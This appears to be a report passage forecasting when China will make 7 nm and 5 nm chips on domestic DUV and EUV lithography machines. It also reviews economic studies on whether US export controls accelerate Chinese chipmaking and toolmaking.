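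We can test the first method on a milestone China has already reached, the immersion machine. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 13 years after its first KrF machine. Adding 13 years to the date of SMEE's first KrF machine gives 2024, which is close, since SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine by September 2025. The other starting point gives a much less accurate estimate. Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine 16 years before ASML's first immersion machine, and adding 16 years to SMEE's start in 2002 gives 2018, seven years too early.

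On this evidence, the calculation that gives 2038 is more credible than the one that gives 2032, but its good result may be partly luck. Yuliangsheng, not SMEE, built the machine that SMIC tested, apparently within three years of its founding. SMEE had never managed to sell dry argon fluoride machines, which were the intermediate step at ASML. If a new company can advance that fast, SMEE's slow record is a poor guide to future progress.

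Using only ASML also leaves out the companies that failed. Nikon and Canon dominated lithography before ASML did, and neither ever produced a commercial EUV machine. A commenter on the AI Futures Project forecast objected that its upper bound is therefore too early, since the true answer could be "never". Another argued that skipping ASML's dead ends must save a lot of time. A third suggested scaling the timeline by the square root of the number of engineers. If China had four times as many engineers as ASML had, this would halve the 8 to 11 years and put 7 nm-capable machines at around 2030. Nobody has shown that lithography follows such a rule, but it illustrates how much the forecast depends on assuming that China will move at ASML's pace.

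The DUV calculation probably overstates the wait in one respect. The 11 years after 2007 include three between ASML's first scanner fit for 7 nm and TSMC's first 7 nm chips, which TSMC spent developing a new manufacturing process. SMIC already has a 7 nm process running on imported scanners, so it would have to fit a new machine into an existing process, which should be quicker. The same shortcut wouldn't apply to EUV, because China has no EUV process to reuse.

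### What could speed or slow China

A Chinese team's largest advantage in building an EUV machine is knowing what worked for ASML. ASML tried liquid xenon as the source of its EUV light before settling on tin droplets, so a Chinese team can start with tin. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese machine is "no doubt" technically feasible and that only the timing is uncertain.

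Much of the knowledge China still lacks is in people's heads. CSET's seven experts rated skilled staff as the most important thing China lacked for making chip equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. China has had some success recruiting such people. SMIC became an important manufacturer after Liang Mong Song arrived with engineers from TSMC and Samsung, and former ASML engineers built the Shenzhen prototype. Chinese hackers have also broken into ASML more than once, according to the AI Futures Project. Stolen designs would help too, though less than people who have built the machines.

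Money is unlikely to run short. The third phase of China's main state chip fund has $48 billion to invest, with lithography among its stated targets. Chinese suppliers also have the state's assurance of demand for their EUV parts, whereas ASML's suppliers had to justify developing theirs without knowing whether the machines would ever sell. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to help. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write, and better simulation could replace some experiments. The project calls the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty, but still expects experiments with real materials to slow much of the work.

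Factory experience is harder to buy. Toolmakers improve a scanner by having a chipmaker use it on real wafers and report what went wrong. TSMC's head of EUV described his company and ASML as "one team", and TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to support it through the unprofitable years. China's chipmakers are smaller and less experienced. SMIC's revenue was $8 billion in 2024, compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. China's chipmakers also have little reason to help domestic toolmakers while they can still run ASML's machines, because every hour spent testing a worse scanner reduces their chip output. SMIC's low yields at its most advanced nodes also leave fewer good wafers for tests.

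The forecasters don't turn these factors into a number. They do cite a paper that gives a sense of what people in the industry consider feasible. In it, Chinese academics and executives, including some from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC, propose that China achieve stable production on a domestic 14 nm chain and trial operation of a 7 nm line built entirely from Chinese equipment, apparently during the five-year plan that runs to 2030. A trial line in 2030 would fit with large-scale use in the early 2030s, near the start of the forecast's range. But industry leaders proposed this target while arguing for more state support, so it is more likely to be too early than too late.

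### Bankers, executives and analysts

In September 2026, the Swiss bank UBS published a more optimistic forecast for immersion DUV. It expects high-volume production of these machines in China between 2028 and 2031 but no Chinese EUV machine within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The bank's analysts examined patents on light sources and lasers, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. They concluded that China "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", as one of them, François-Xavier Bouvignies, put it in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*.

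ASML's customers took 15 years from 2004 to begin mass production with EUV. At the same pace from 2026, China would begin in 2041, which is within the AI Futures Project's forecast range for EUV. But laser patents don't measure progress on mirrors, the Shenzhen prototype's main weakness.

UBS and the AI Futures Project give dates for immersion DUV that are several years apart, probably because they are forecasting different milestones. None of the coverage ties UBS's forecast to 7 nm chips. ASML had an immersion machine good enough for 22 nm chips in 2009, but TSMC didn't make 7 nm chips until nine years later. A Chinese machine could therefore be in steady use for 28 nm chips by 2030 without contradicting the mid-2030s forecast.

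Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, does disagree with it. Asked in a March 2026 interview whether China would have fully indigenous DUV by 2030, he answered "for sure". He also expected China to have working EUV machines by then, but only a few, because ASML needed another five to seven years of "production hell" to get from a working machine to mass production. Adding those years to 2030 gives 2035 to 2037 for mass production, slightly earlier than the AI Futures Project's dates for EUV. Patel was less certain that China's whole chip supply chain would be domestic by 2030, saying only that it was possible.

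ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that Chinese chipmaking was 10 to 15 years behind the West's, Shilov reports in *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. The remark estimates the size of the gap and doesn't give a date when domestic supply will arrive, though people quote it as a forecast. If Chinese chipmaking in 2024 stood where the West's had been between 2009 and 2014, and then advanced at the West's old pace, it would reach the West's 2018 level between 2028 and 2033 and still be 10 to 15 years behind. ASML also has a commercial stake in how soon governments think China can replace it.

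| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouquet, in Shilov | 2024 | Level with the West in chipmaking | Executive's judgement | 10–15 years behind |
| Chinese government, in Reuters | By December 2025 | First working chips from the EUV prototype | Official target | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | December 2025 | First working chips from the EUV prototype | Inside knowledge | 2030 |
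| Patel | March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines | Analyst's judgement | By 2030 |
| Patel | March 2026 | Working EUV machines, few in number | Analyst's judgement | By 2030 |
| Ahn, in The Star | April 2026 | EUV machine for high-volume production | Expert's judgement | Probably after 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | 7 nm chips in volume on Chinese immersion DUV | ASML's history | 2032–2038 |
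| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | 5 nm chips in volume on Chinese EUV | ASML's history | 2037–2044 |
| UBS, in TrendForce | September 2026 | Immersion DUV in high-volume production | Patents | 2028–2031 |
| UBS, in TrendForce | September 2026 | Chinese EUV machine | Patents | Probably after 2036 |

Forecasters agree fairly well about EUV when each milestone is considered separately. They expect a few working machines around 2030 at the earliest and high-volume production in the second half of the 2030s or later. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all of them reason from ASML's history. They disagree more about immersion DUV. Patel's date is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, because "fully indigenous" would exclude the Japanese lenses and stages that he says Chinese builders still buy in some cases.

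### The July 2026 production report

A month after the AI Futures Project published its forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* revealed the immersion machines that Reuters then traced to Aishengna. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, presented the news as an embarrassment for analysts who "wrote off" China's ambitions. Its title misstates the forecast, whose range begins in 2032.

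More importantly, the forecast is about large-scale factory use of machines that can make 7 nm chips, whereas Aishengna plans five 28 nm-class machines for 2026. Those machines still need testing.

The news should still move the forecast slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project had expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine like ASML's 2009 NXT:1950i by about 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Financial Times* has compared the Chinese design to that machine. If the scanners that Aishengna is making in 2026 perform as well as the NXT:1950i, China is a year ahead of the project's forecast. ASML needed six more years to build a scanner fit for 7 nm, and TSMC's 7 nm production followed three years after that. The second method would then give 2032 for the scanner and 2035 for production, instead of 2033 and 2036. If the machine that SMIC tested in 2025 was already that good, the dates become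 2031 and 2034.

This correction is small and rests on a comparison of designs. Nobody outside the project has published a measurement of the machine's speed or alignment. The forecasters had posted no response under their article by the day after the news, but the article had already advised readers to ignore single announcements and watch whether chipmakers use the machines. By that standard, large orders from SMIC after it has tested the first five would be much stronger evidence than the July report. The forecast would be plainly wrong if SMIC were selling 7 nm chips made in volume on Chinese scanners by, say, 2029.

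### From a good machine to enough of them

If Aishengna's scanners worked well, seven or eight of them could handle 20,000 wafers a month, enough for the logic dies of several million Ascend chips a year. A scanner that exposes 140 wafers an hour, the threshold in RAND's question, and runs 80 per cent of the time makes about 82,000 exposures a month. James cites an estimate that a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 multipatterning masks up to the second layer of wiring. Assuming that other fine layers bring the total to 30 immersion exposures per wafer, one scanner could handle about 2,700 wafers a month.

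The 25 machines that Aishengna plans by the end of 2027 could in principle process 68,000 wafers a month, roughly SMIC's whole capacity for 7 nm and denser chips by SemiAnalysis's estimates. For logic chips, the machines' quality is therefore a bigger problem than their number. If slow operation, frequent breakdowns and spoiled wafers cut each machine's output to a fifth of this rate, total output would be about 14,000 wafers a month. The machines couldn't be used for 7 nm chips at all if they didn't align their passes accurately enough.

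Memory production needs many more scanners. CXMT is on course to start about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and because it has no EUV machines, its newer memory also relies on immersion multipatterning. If each wafer needed only ten exposures, an illustrative figure, CXMT would need 43 scanners of the same speed. Replacing all 340 or so imported DUV machines in Chinese factories would take 17 years at Aishengna's planned rate of 20 a year. Patel guesses, in what he calls "a shot in the dark", that China might make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030. At that rate, replacing them would take under four years.

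Cost is a minor obstacle by comparison. ASML charges nearly $90 million for an immersion machine, so 100 would cost nearly $9 billion. TrendForce reports that Goldman Sachs expects Chinese factories to spend $44.3 billion on equipment in 2026 and $60.7 billion in 2028.

*Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of Patel's interview, gives a rule of thumb that making one gigawatt of AI chips a year takes 3.5 EUV machines. Patel says OpenAI ended 2025 with about two gigawatts of computing capacity and expects it to have ten by the end of 2027. Making ten gigawatts of chips in one year would take 35 EUV machines as good as ASML's. China's first few machines would therefore matter more for what engineers learned from them than for the chips they made.

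ASML's history also suggests how long the build-up might take. Its first EUV machine for high-volume production shipped in 2017, chipmakers used it for 7 nm chips in 2019 and 5 nm chips in 2020, and by 2026 ASML was making about 70 EUV machines a year. If we extend the AI Futures Project's method to cover the six years from 2020 to 2026, China would reach 70 a year sometime between 2043 and 2050. That may be too pessimistic, because ASML's early EUV machines mostly made chips for smartphones, and tens of machines a year were enough to meet demand. The forecasters think Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 a year from the start, which would give suppliers a reason to expand sooner.

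### The parts that a scanner can't do without

None of these dates guarantees indigenous supply, because a chain is complete only when its slowest part is ready. A scanner needs a laser. It also needs photoresist and a coater track, the machine that spreads the resist on the wafer, bakes it and develops the pattern afterwards. James reports on how far Chinese suppliers have got with each:

- Kingsemi of Shenyang makes coater tracks for the 28 nm class and is working on 14 nm. Tokyo Electron had 89 per cent of the world market in 2022.
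- RSLaser of Beijing has a prototype laser of the right wavelength, but for dry machines of the 90 nm and 65 nm classes. Three foreign companies hold more than 80 per cent of the market.
- The chairman of Xuzhou B&C, a resist maker, puts mass production of China's most important advanced resists five years away. Another Chinese company, Nata, had a customer approve its resist in 2020 and has sold little since.

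Lasers are the most serious gap, because a laser for a 65 nm-class dry machine is generations behind what an immersion scanner needs. Aishengna's machines contain some critical Japanese parts, and the laser could well be one of them.

A forecast for the whole chain should be later than the forecast for its scanner, even if every part is on schedule. If the scanner, laser, resist and track each have an 80 per cent chance of being ready for 7 nm production by a given year, and those chances are independent, the chance that all four will be ready is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. In reality the chances are linked, because the same ministries fund all four parts and the same shortage of precision engineering could delay them all, so the true figure would be between 41 and 80 per cent. A real chain also has far more than four parts. Apart from Patel's "possible" and the Chinese proposal for a trial line,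 none of these forecasters has put a date on a 7 nm chain with no foreign parts. If their dates for the scanner are right, the late 2030s seems a more reasonable guess for the chain than 2030.

### Forecasts that have come due

Few predictions about Chinese lithography have reached their target dates. Among those that have, predictions about chips tend to err in the opposite direction from predictions about machines.

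SMIC's first 7 nm process showed in 2022 that outsiders had been too pessimistic about Chinese chipmaking. They had underestimated how far good engineers could push imported scanners, and that mistake has little bearing on how fast China can build its own scanners.

Promises about Chinese machines have mostly been too optimistic. A state programme commissioned a dry argon fluoride scanner from SMEE in 2002 but didn't get one, so a second programme began in 2008. SMEE's eventual prototype didn't sell, and its 28 nm machine was always supposed to be half a year away, according to The Insider's expert. An SMEE shareholder announced in late 2023 that the machine existed, then withdrew the claim. Rumours of Chinese 5 nm capability also circulated for years, and CSIS says they have all proved false.

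RAND's question about immersion DUV had a deadline of 1 January 2026. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine by then, but no public evidence shows that any Chinese scanner could expose 140 wafers an hour. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares the public's predictions with those of an expert panel. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026), and had stressed how little time China had, so they presumably gave the event a lower probability than the public did. But when an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2 per cent always scores better than one of 5 per cent, so a single question is hardly a test of who forecasts better.

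The newer companies have a better record than SMEE, though it is very short. In September 2025 Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027 at the earliest, and Aishengna, which took in Yuliangsheng's engineers, reportedly began making machines in July 2026. Reuters likewise found an EUV prototype years before analysts had expected one. When Fouquet said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, the Shenzhen team had already finished this prototype. He may still be right, since ASML needed another 18 years after reaching the same stage. But SMEE's broken promises are a weak reason to dismiss the current projects, because SMEE no longer seems to lead them.

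## Studies of whether the restrictions speed up the alternatives

When a Chinese factory could freely buy ASML scanners, it had little reason to risk its output on one from SMEE. Critics of the export controls argue that the controls changed this. When foreign suppliers leave, Chinese ones get their orders, investors and the state have more reason to fund those Chinese suppliers, and AI developers have more reason to save compute. If so, the restrictions would speed up both domestic chipmaking and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

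Economists have tested parts of this claim by comparing how companies affected by a control changed after it took effect with how similar, unaffected companies changed over the same period. For example, if the affected companies' yearly patents rise from 10 to 13 while the others' rise from 10 to 14, the estimated effect is a loss of one patent a year, even though the affected companies patented more than before.

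### What companies did after losing American suppliers

Most of these studies use the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence, which is usually refused. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) traced the supply links of Chinese companies on this and two related lists. American suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, and often to other Chinese customers too. The suppliers did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries within three years to replace them. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

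The listed Chinese companies formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and non-American companies that already supplied them earned more. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, whose sales to China grew until the Dutch government tightened its own rules. So some of the lost business went to Chinese companies and some to companies in allied countries. But new supply links give little evidence of whether the replacement products were as good.

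In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied innovation directly, using an older export control. In 2006 US officials drafted a rule restricting 77 categories of goods with possible military uses in China, but they dropped 18 of these before the rule took effect in 2007. The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with those that had imported only the dropped ones, about 10,400 companies in all.

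Importers of the restricted goods bought 90 per cent less of them by value from the United States and 55 per cent less from the world overall, so other countries did not fill the gap. The importers then increased their R&D spending and patenting by 40 to 50 per cent relative to the comparison group. Much of the new patenting was unrelated to the restricted goods, which suggests that companies were redesigning around the missing inputs as well as copying them. The importers' sales still fell by 3.4 per cent.

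Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, by contrast, patents related to those goods more than quadrupled, while other patents hardly changed. But the increase was only from about 0.02 to about 0.09 patents a year per supplier, or roughly one a year for every 11 suppliers. Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from tax invoices of 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that entered the business because of the rule would therefore count as an existing supplier, which could exaggerate the effect.

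The comparison isn't a true experiment either, because officials chose which goods to drop partly by how easily China could buy them elsewhere. When the researchers instead matched companies on size, growth and past innovation, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found the opposite for companies on the Entity List. It identified 182 listed companies among about 28,000 Chinese companies that patent regularly, and matched them with unlisted ones that had similar patent records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or 14 per cent after adjusting for how often other patents cited them.

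The whole decline came from companies that had worked with inventors in the United States. On some measures, companies without such partners patented more. This may explain much of the disagreement with the 2007 study. A company that loses a component can try to design a substitute, but that is harder if it also loses its research partners.

The two studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields and fell in fields that use technology from the sanctioned fields. The New York Fed paper found new supply links. Together, these findings suggest that controls help Chinese suppliers most and their customers least. In the AI industry, the suppliers are toolmakers and memory makers, and the customers at the end of the supply chain are model developers.

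Other studies of the Entity List also have conflicting results. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports more patents and R&D spending at publicly traded companies between 2017 and 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that publicly traded manufacturers spent more on R&D relative to their size, partly because they received government subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared matched companies from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase.

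*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines company finances using data up to 2024. Listed companies lost more than half their revenue relative to similar companies, but their solvency didn't change significantly. A shrinking company has less to spend on research, however strong its motive to develop alternatives. The sample covers only 149 of more than 1,200 listed organisations, with average revenue before listing of about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million), so it is weak evidence about a company as large as Huawei. Albertson and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies had moved business to new, unlisted affiliates, which would make the losses look larger than they were.

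| Study | Affected companies | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods restricted in 2007 | Importers of goods dropped from the rule | R&D spending +49%, patents +41% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,321 Chinese suppliers of restricted goods | 677 suppliers of dropped goods | Related patents +361% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 companies on the Entity List | Unlisted companies with similar patent records | Patents −10%, adjusted for quality −14% |
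| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers on the Entity List | Other traded manufacturers | R&D intensity +17% the next year |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies on the Entity List | Matched companies | No rise in R&D |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 companies on the Entity List | About 2,100 similar companies | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36% |

### What a patent count can show

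A patent doesn't show that a factory can use the claimed invention, and a company under sanctions may prefer to keep its best work secret. Huawei, for example, publishes very little about its lithography projects.

Patent counts also depend on where companies file. Sanctions that close foreign markets give a company less reason to patent abroad, even if it invents as much as before. Only about 1 per cent of Chinese patents are also filed in the United States, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), so researchers who look only at those miss nearly all Chinese patents. Patent shares can also mislead. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields relative to others. That fall would have raised the Chinese share of patents in those fields even if Chinese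 companies had invented no more than before.

Raw patent totals are even weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China semiconductor patent applications skyrocket amid US export restrictions* reports a 42 per cent rise in Chinese chip patents, which the law firm Mathys & Squire attributes to China's response to the restrictions. The figure has no comparison group, and over 22,000 Chinese chip-related companies had shut since the sanctions began in 2019.

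### Sales of Chinese chips

Chinese AI chips have gained a lot of market share in China. The research firm IDC counted 2.0 million data-centre AI chips shipped there in the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia supplied 34 per cent of them and Huawei 28 per cent. Alibaba's T-Head followed with 7 per cent, Cambricon with 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4 and Hygon with 3.

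IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments rose by about 5 per cent from a year earlier. Nvidia shipped some 530,000 fewer chips and everyone else about 640,000 more, so in units the Chinese gains mostly replaced lost Nvidia sales. The figures can't show whether China gained or lost compute, because IDC doesn't say which Nvidia models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. That uncertainty may also explain why Jensen Huang could say in the spring that Nvidia's share had "dropped to zero".

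Chinese suppliers look weaker when measured by value. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, includes an estimate that China accounts for 6 per cent of the world's AI chip supply and 20 to 30 per cent of demand. On that estimate, Chinese companies met between a fifth and a third of domestic demand if they sold all their chips at home.

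Even so, their revenue is growing quickly. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Two smaller designers, MetaX and Moore Threads, each had revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan ($225 million) in the third quarter, several times as much as a year before. CXMT's revenue rose sevenfold to 118.7 billion yuan, but Zhang reports that higher memory prices during a shortage contributed to this. Those prices would have helped CXMT even without export controls.

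Because Beijing also restricts imports of Nvidia chips, the market shares measure the combined effect of two governments' policies.

### Purchases of Chinese machines

Chinese-made machines were about 35 per cent of the equipment installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, as Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share of spending on new equipment was only about 23 per cent, according to 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. The spending share is probably lower because factories still import many of their most expensive machines.

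A former employee of the toolmaker Naura told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and gave Chinese companies little chance, but that after the 2023 restrictions factories "had no choice but to work with domestic suppliers". This is the most direct account of the mechanism the critics describe, though it comes from one person who worked at a company that benefited. State money alone had not persuaded factories to give Chinese machines the trials they needed.

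By late 2025 Beijing was requiring at least half the equipment in any new production capacity to be Chinese, according to three people cited in a Reuters report reproduced by SoylentNews. The rule is unpublished. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they are more flexible about advanced lines for which China lacks machines, according to TechRider's *China impune utilizarea a 50% echipamente locale în noile fabrici*. Some chipmakers aim higher, including YMTC, which wants 70 per cent domestic tools but still depends on foreign ones for its advanced memory, as Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

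The rule makes factories buy Chinese machines even when they could still import better ones, so Chinese policy caused part of the growth since then. It is harder to say whether the controls led to that policy.

### Scarcity as a spur or a brake

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the critics' case that the controls encourage efficiency. It argues that DeepSeek's engineers had to find efficient methods because they couldn't simply add more hardware, while American developers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well. It also warns that broad controls cost American companies sales while doing little for US leadership. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent push for autonomy in chipmaking.

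CSIS answers the first argument in its report on DeepSeek, noting that the company's savings continued a trend American researchers had led for more than a decade. American developers had already found some of the same methods without publishing them, and companies with plenty of chips also benefit from saving compute. The controls very probably did prompt DeepSeek's work on its network software, which suits the H800's slow connections so well that analysts take it as evidence of which chips the company used. But mixture of experts is just as useful to a company with unrestricted chips.

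China's ambitions are also older than the controls. The state commissioned its first scanner from SMEE in 2002, announced Made in China 2025 in 2015 and published an AI strategy in 2017 that called for major breakthroughs by 2025. These plans weaken the claim that the controls created China's motive for developing alternatives, but they don't show that the plans would have worked as fast without the controls. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. He also said that recent breakthroughs had eased his concerns about the controls.

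CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* accepts that American companies lose sales but argues that their position relative to competitors matters more, and that the greater danger is foreign rivals taking the business and helping China anyway. The New York Fed's findings about non-American suppliers support that concern. The Fed's data give only limited support to the fear that lost sales will stop American companies from investing, since capital spending held up.

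The controls send customers to Huawei, but they also limit its access to the memory and equipment it needs to make chips for them. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished processor, compared with three months at TSMC for similar processes. Better access to foreign tools would probably let SMIC make more chips now but leave Chinese toolmakers with fewer orders. A control can therefore reduce China's chip output for years and still help China develop a domestic supply sooner.

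### Finding a China without controls

To measure the net effect, researchers would need to know how Chinese industry would have developed without the restrictions. The Entity List makes this difficult because US officials choose companies for their strategic importance, and the Chinese government would probably have supported many of those companies anyway. If a listed company receives a larger subsidy, the extra research it funds is an effect of the listing only if the government increased the subsidy because of the listing.

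Restrictions can also affect the comparison companies. If they lead SMIC to buy from every Chinese toolmaker, listed and unlisted toolmakers both gain, and a comparison between them shows no effect. Company studies can therefore miss the industry-wide change that critics care about most. None of the company studies above isolates the effect of the October 2022 chip controls.

The effect of the export controls is hard to isolate because too much else happened at the same time. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) measures how often programmers copied AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, around four US policy events. The first two, the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the October chip controls, were eight weeks apart, and ChatGPT appeared eight weeks after that. The last, the rule of 2 December 2024, came in the same month that DeepSeek released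 V3. The study compares AI projects with other software, but a boom in AI would make the two groups diverge with or without export controls. Tariffs make the effect on Chinese chipmakers even harder to isolate. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) attributes a fall in Chinese R&D to US tariffs and finds no significant effect from sanctions.

Comparing types of machine avoids some of these problems, because state funding and the AI boom affect every type. In January 2026 CNews reported domestic shares of over 40 per cent for etching and thin-film machines, 25 per cent for measuring machines and 18 per cent for lithography machines. Since 2022 the share had risen by ten percentage points for measuring machines and by six for lithography machines, which are under some of the tightest foreign restrictions. If losing foreign suppliers were enough to produce domestic ones, the share for lithography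 machines should have risen more. But they are also the hardest to build, and a few years may be too short for the extra orders to show results.
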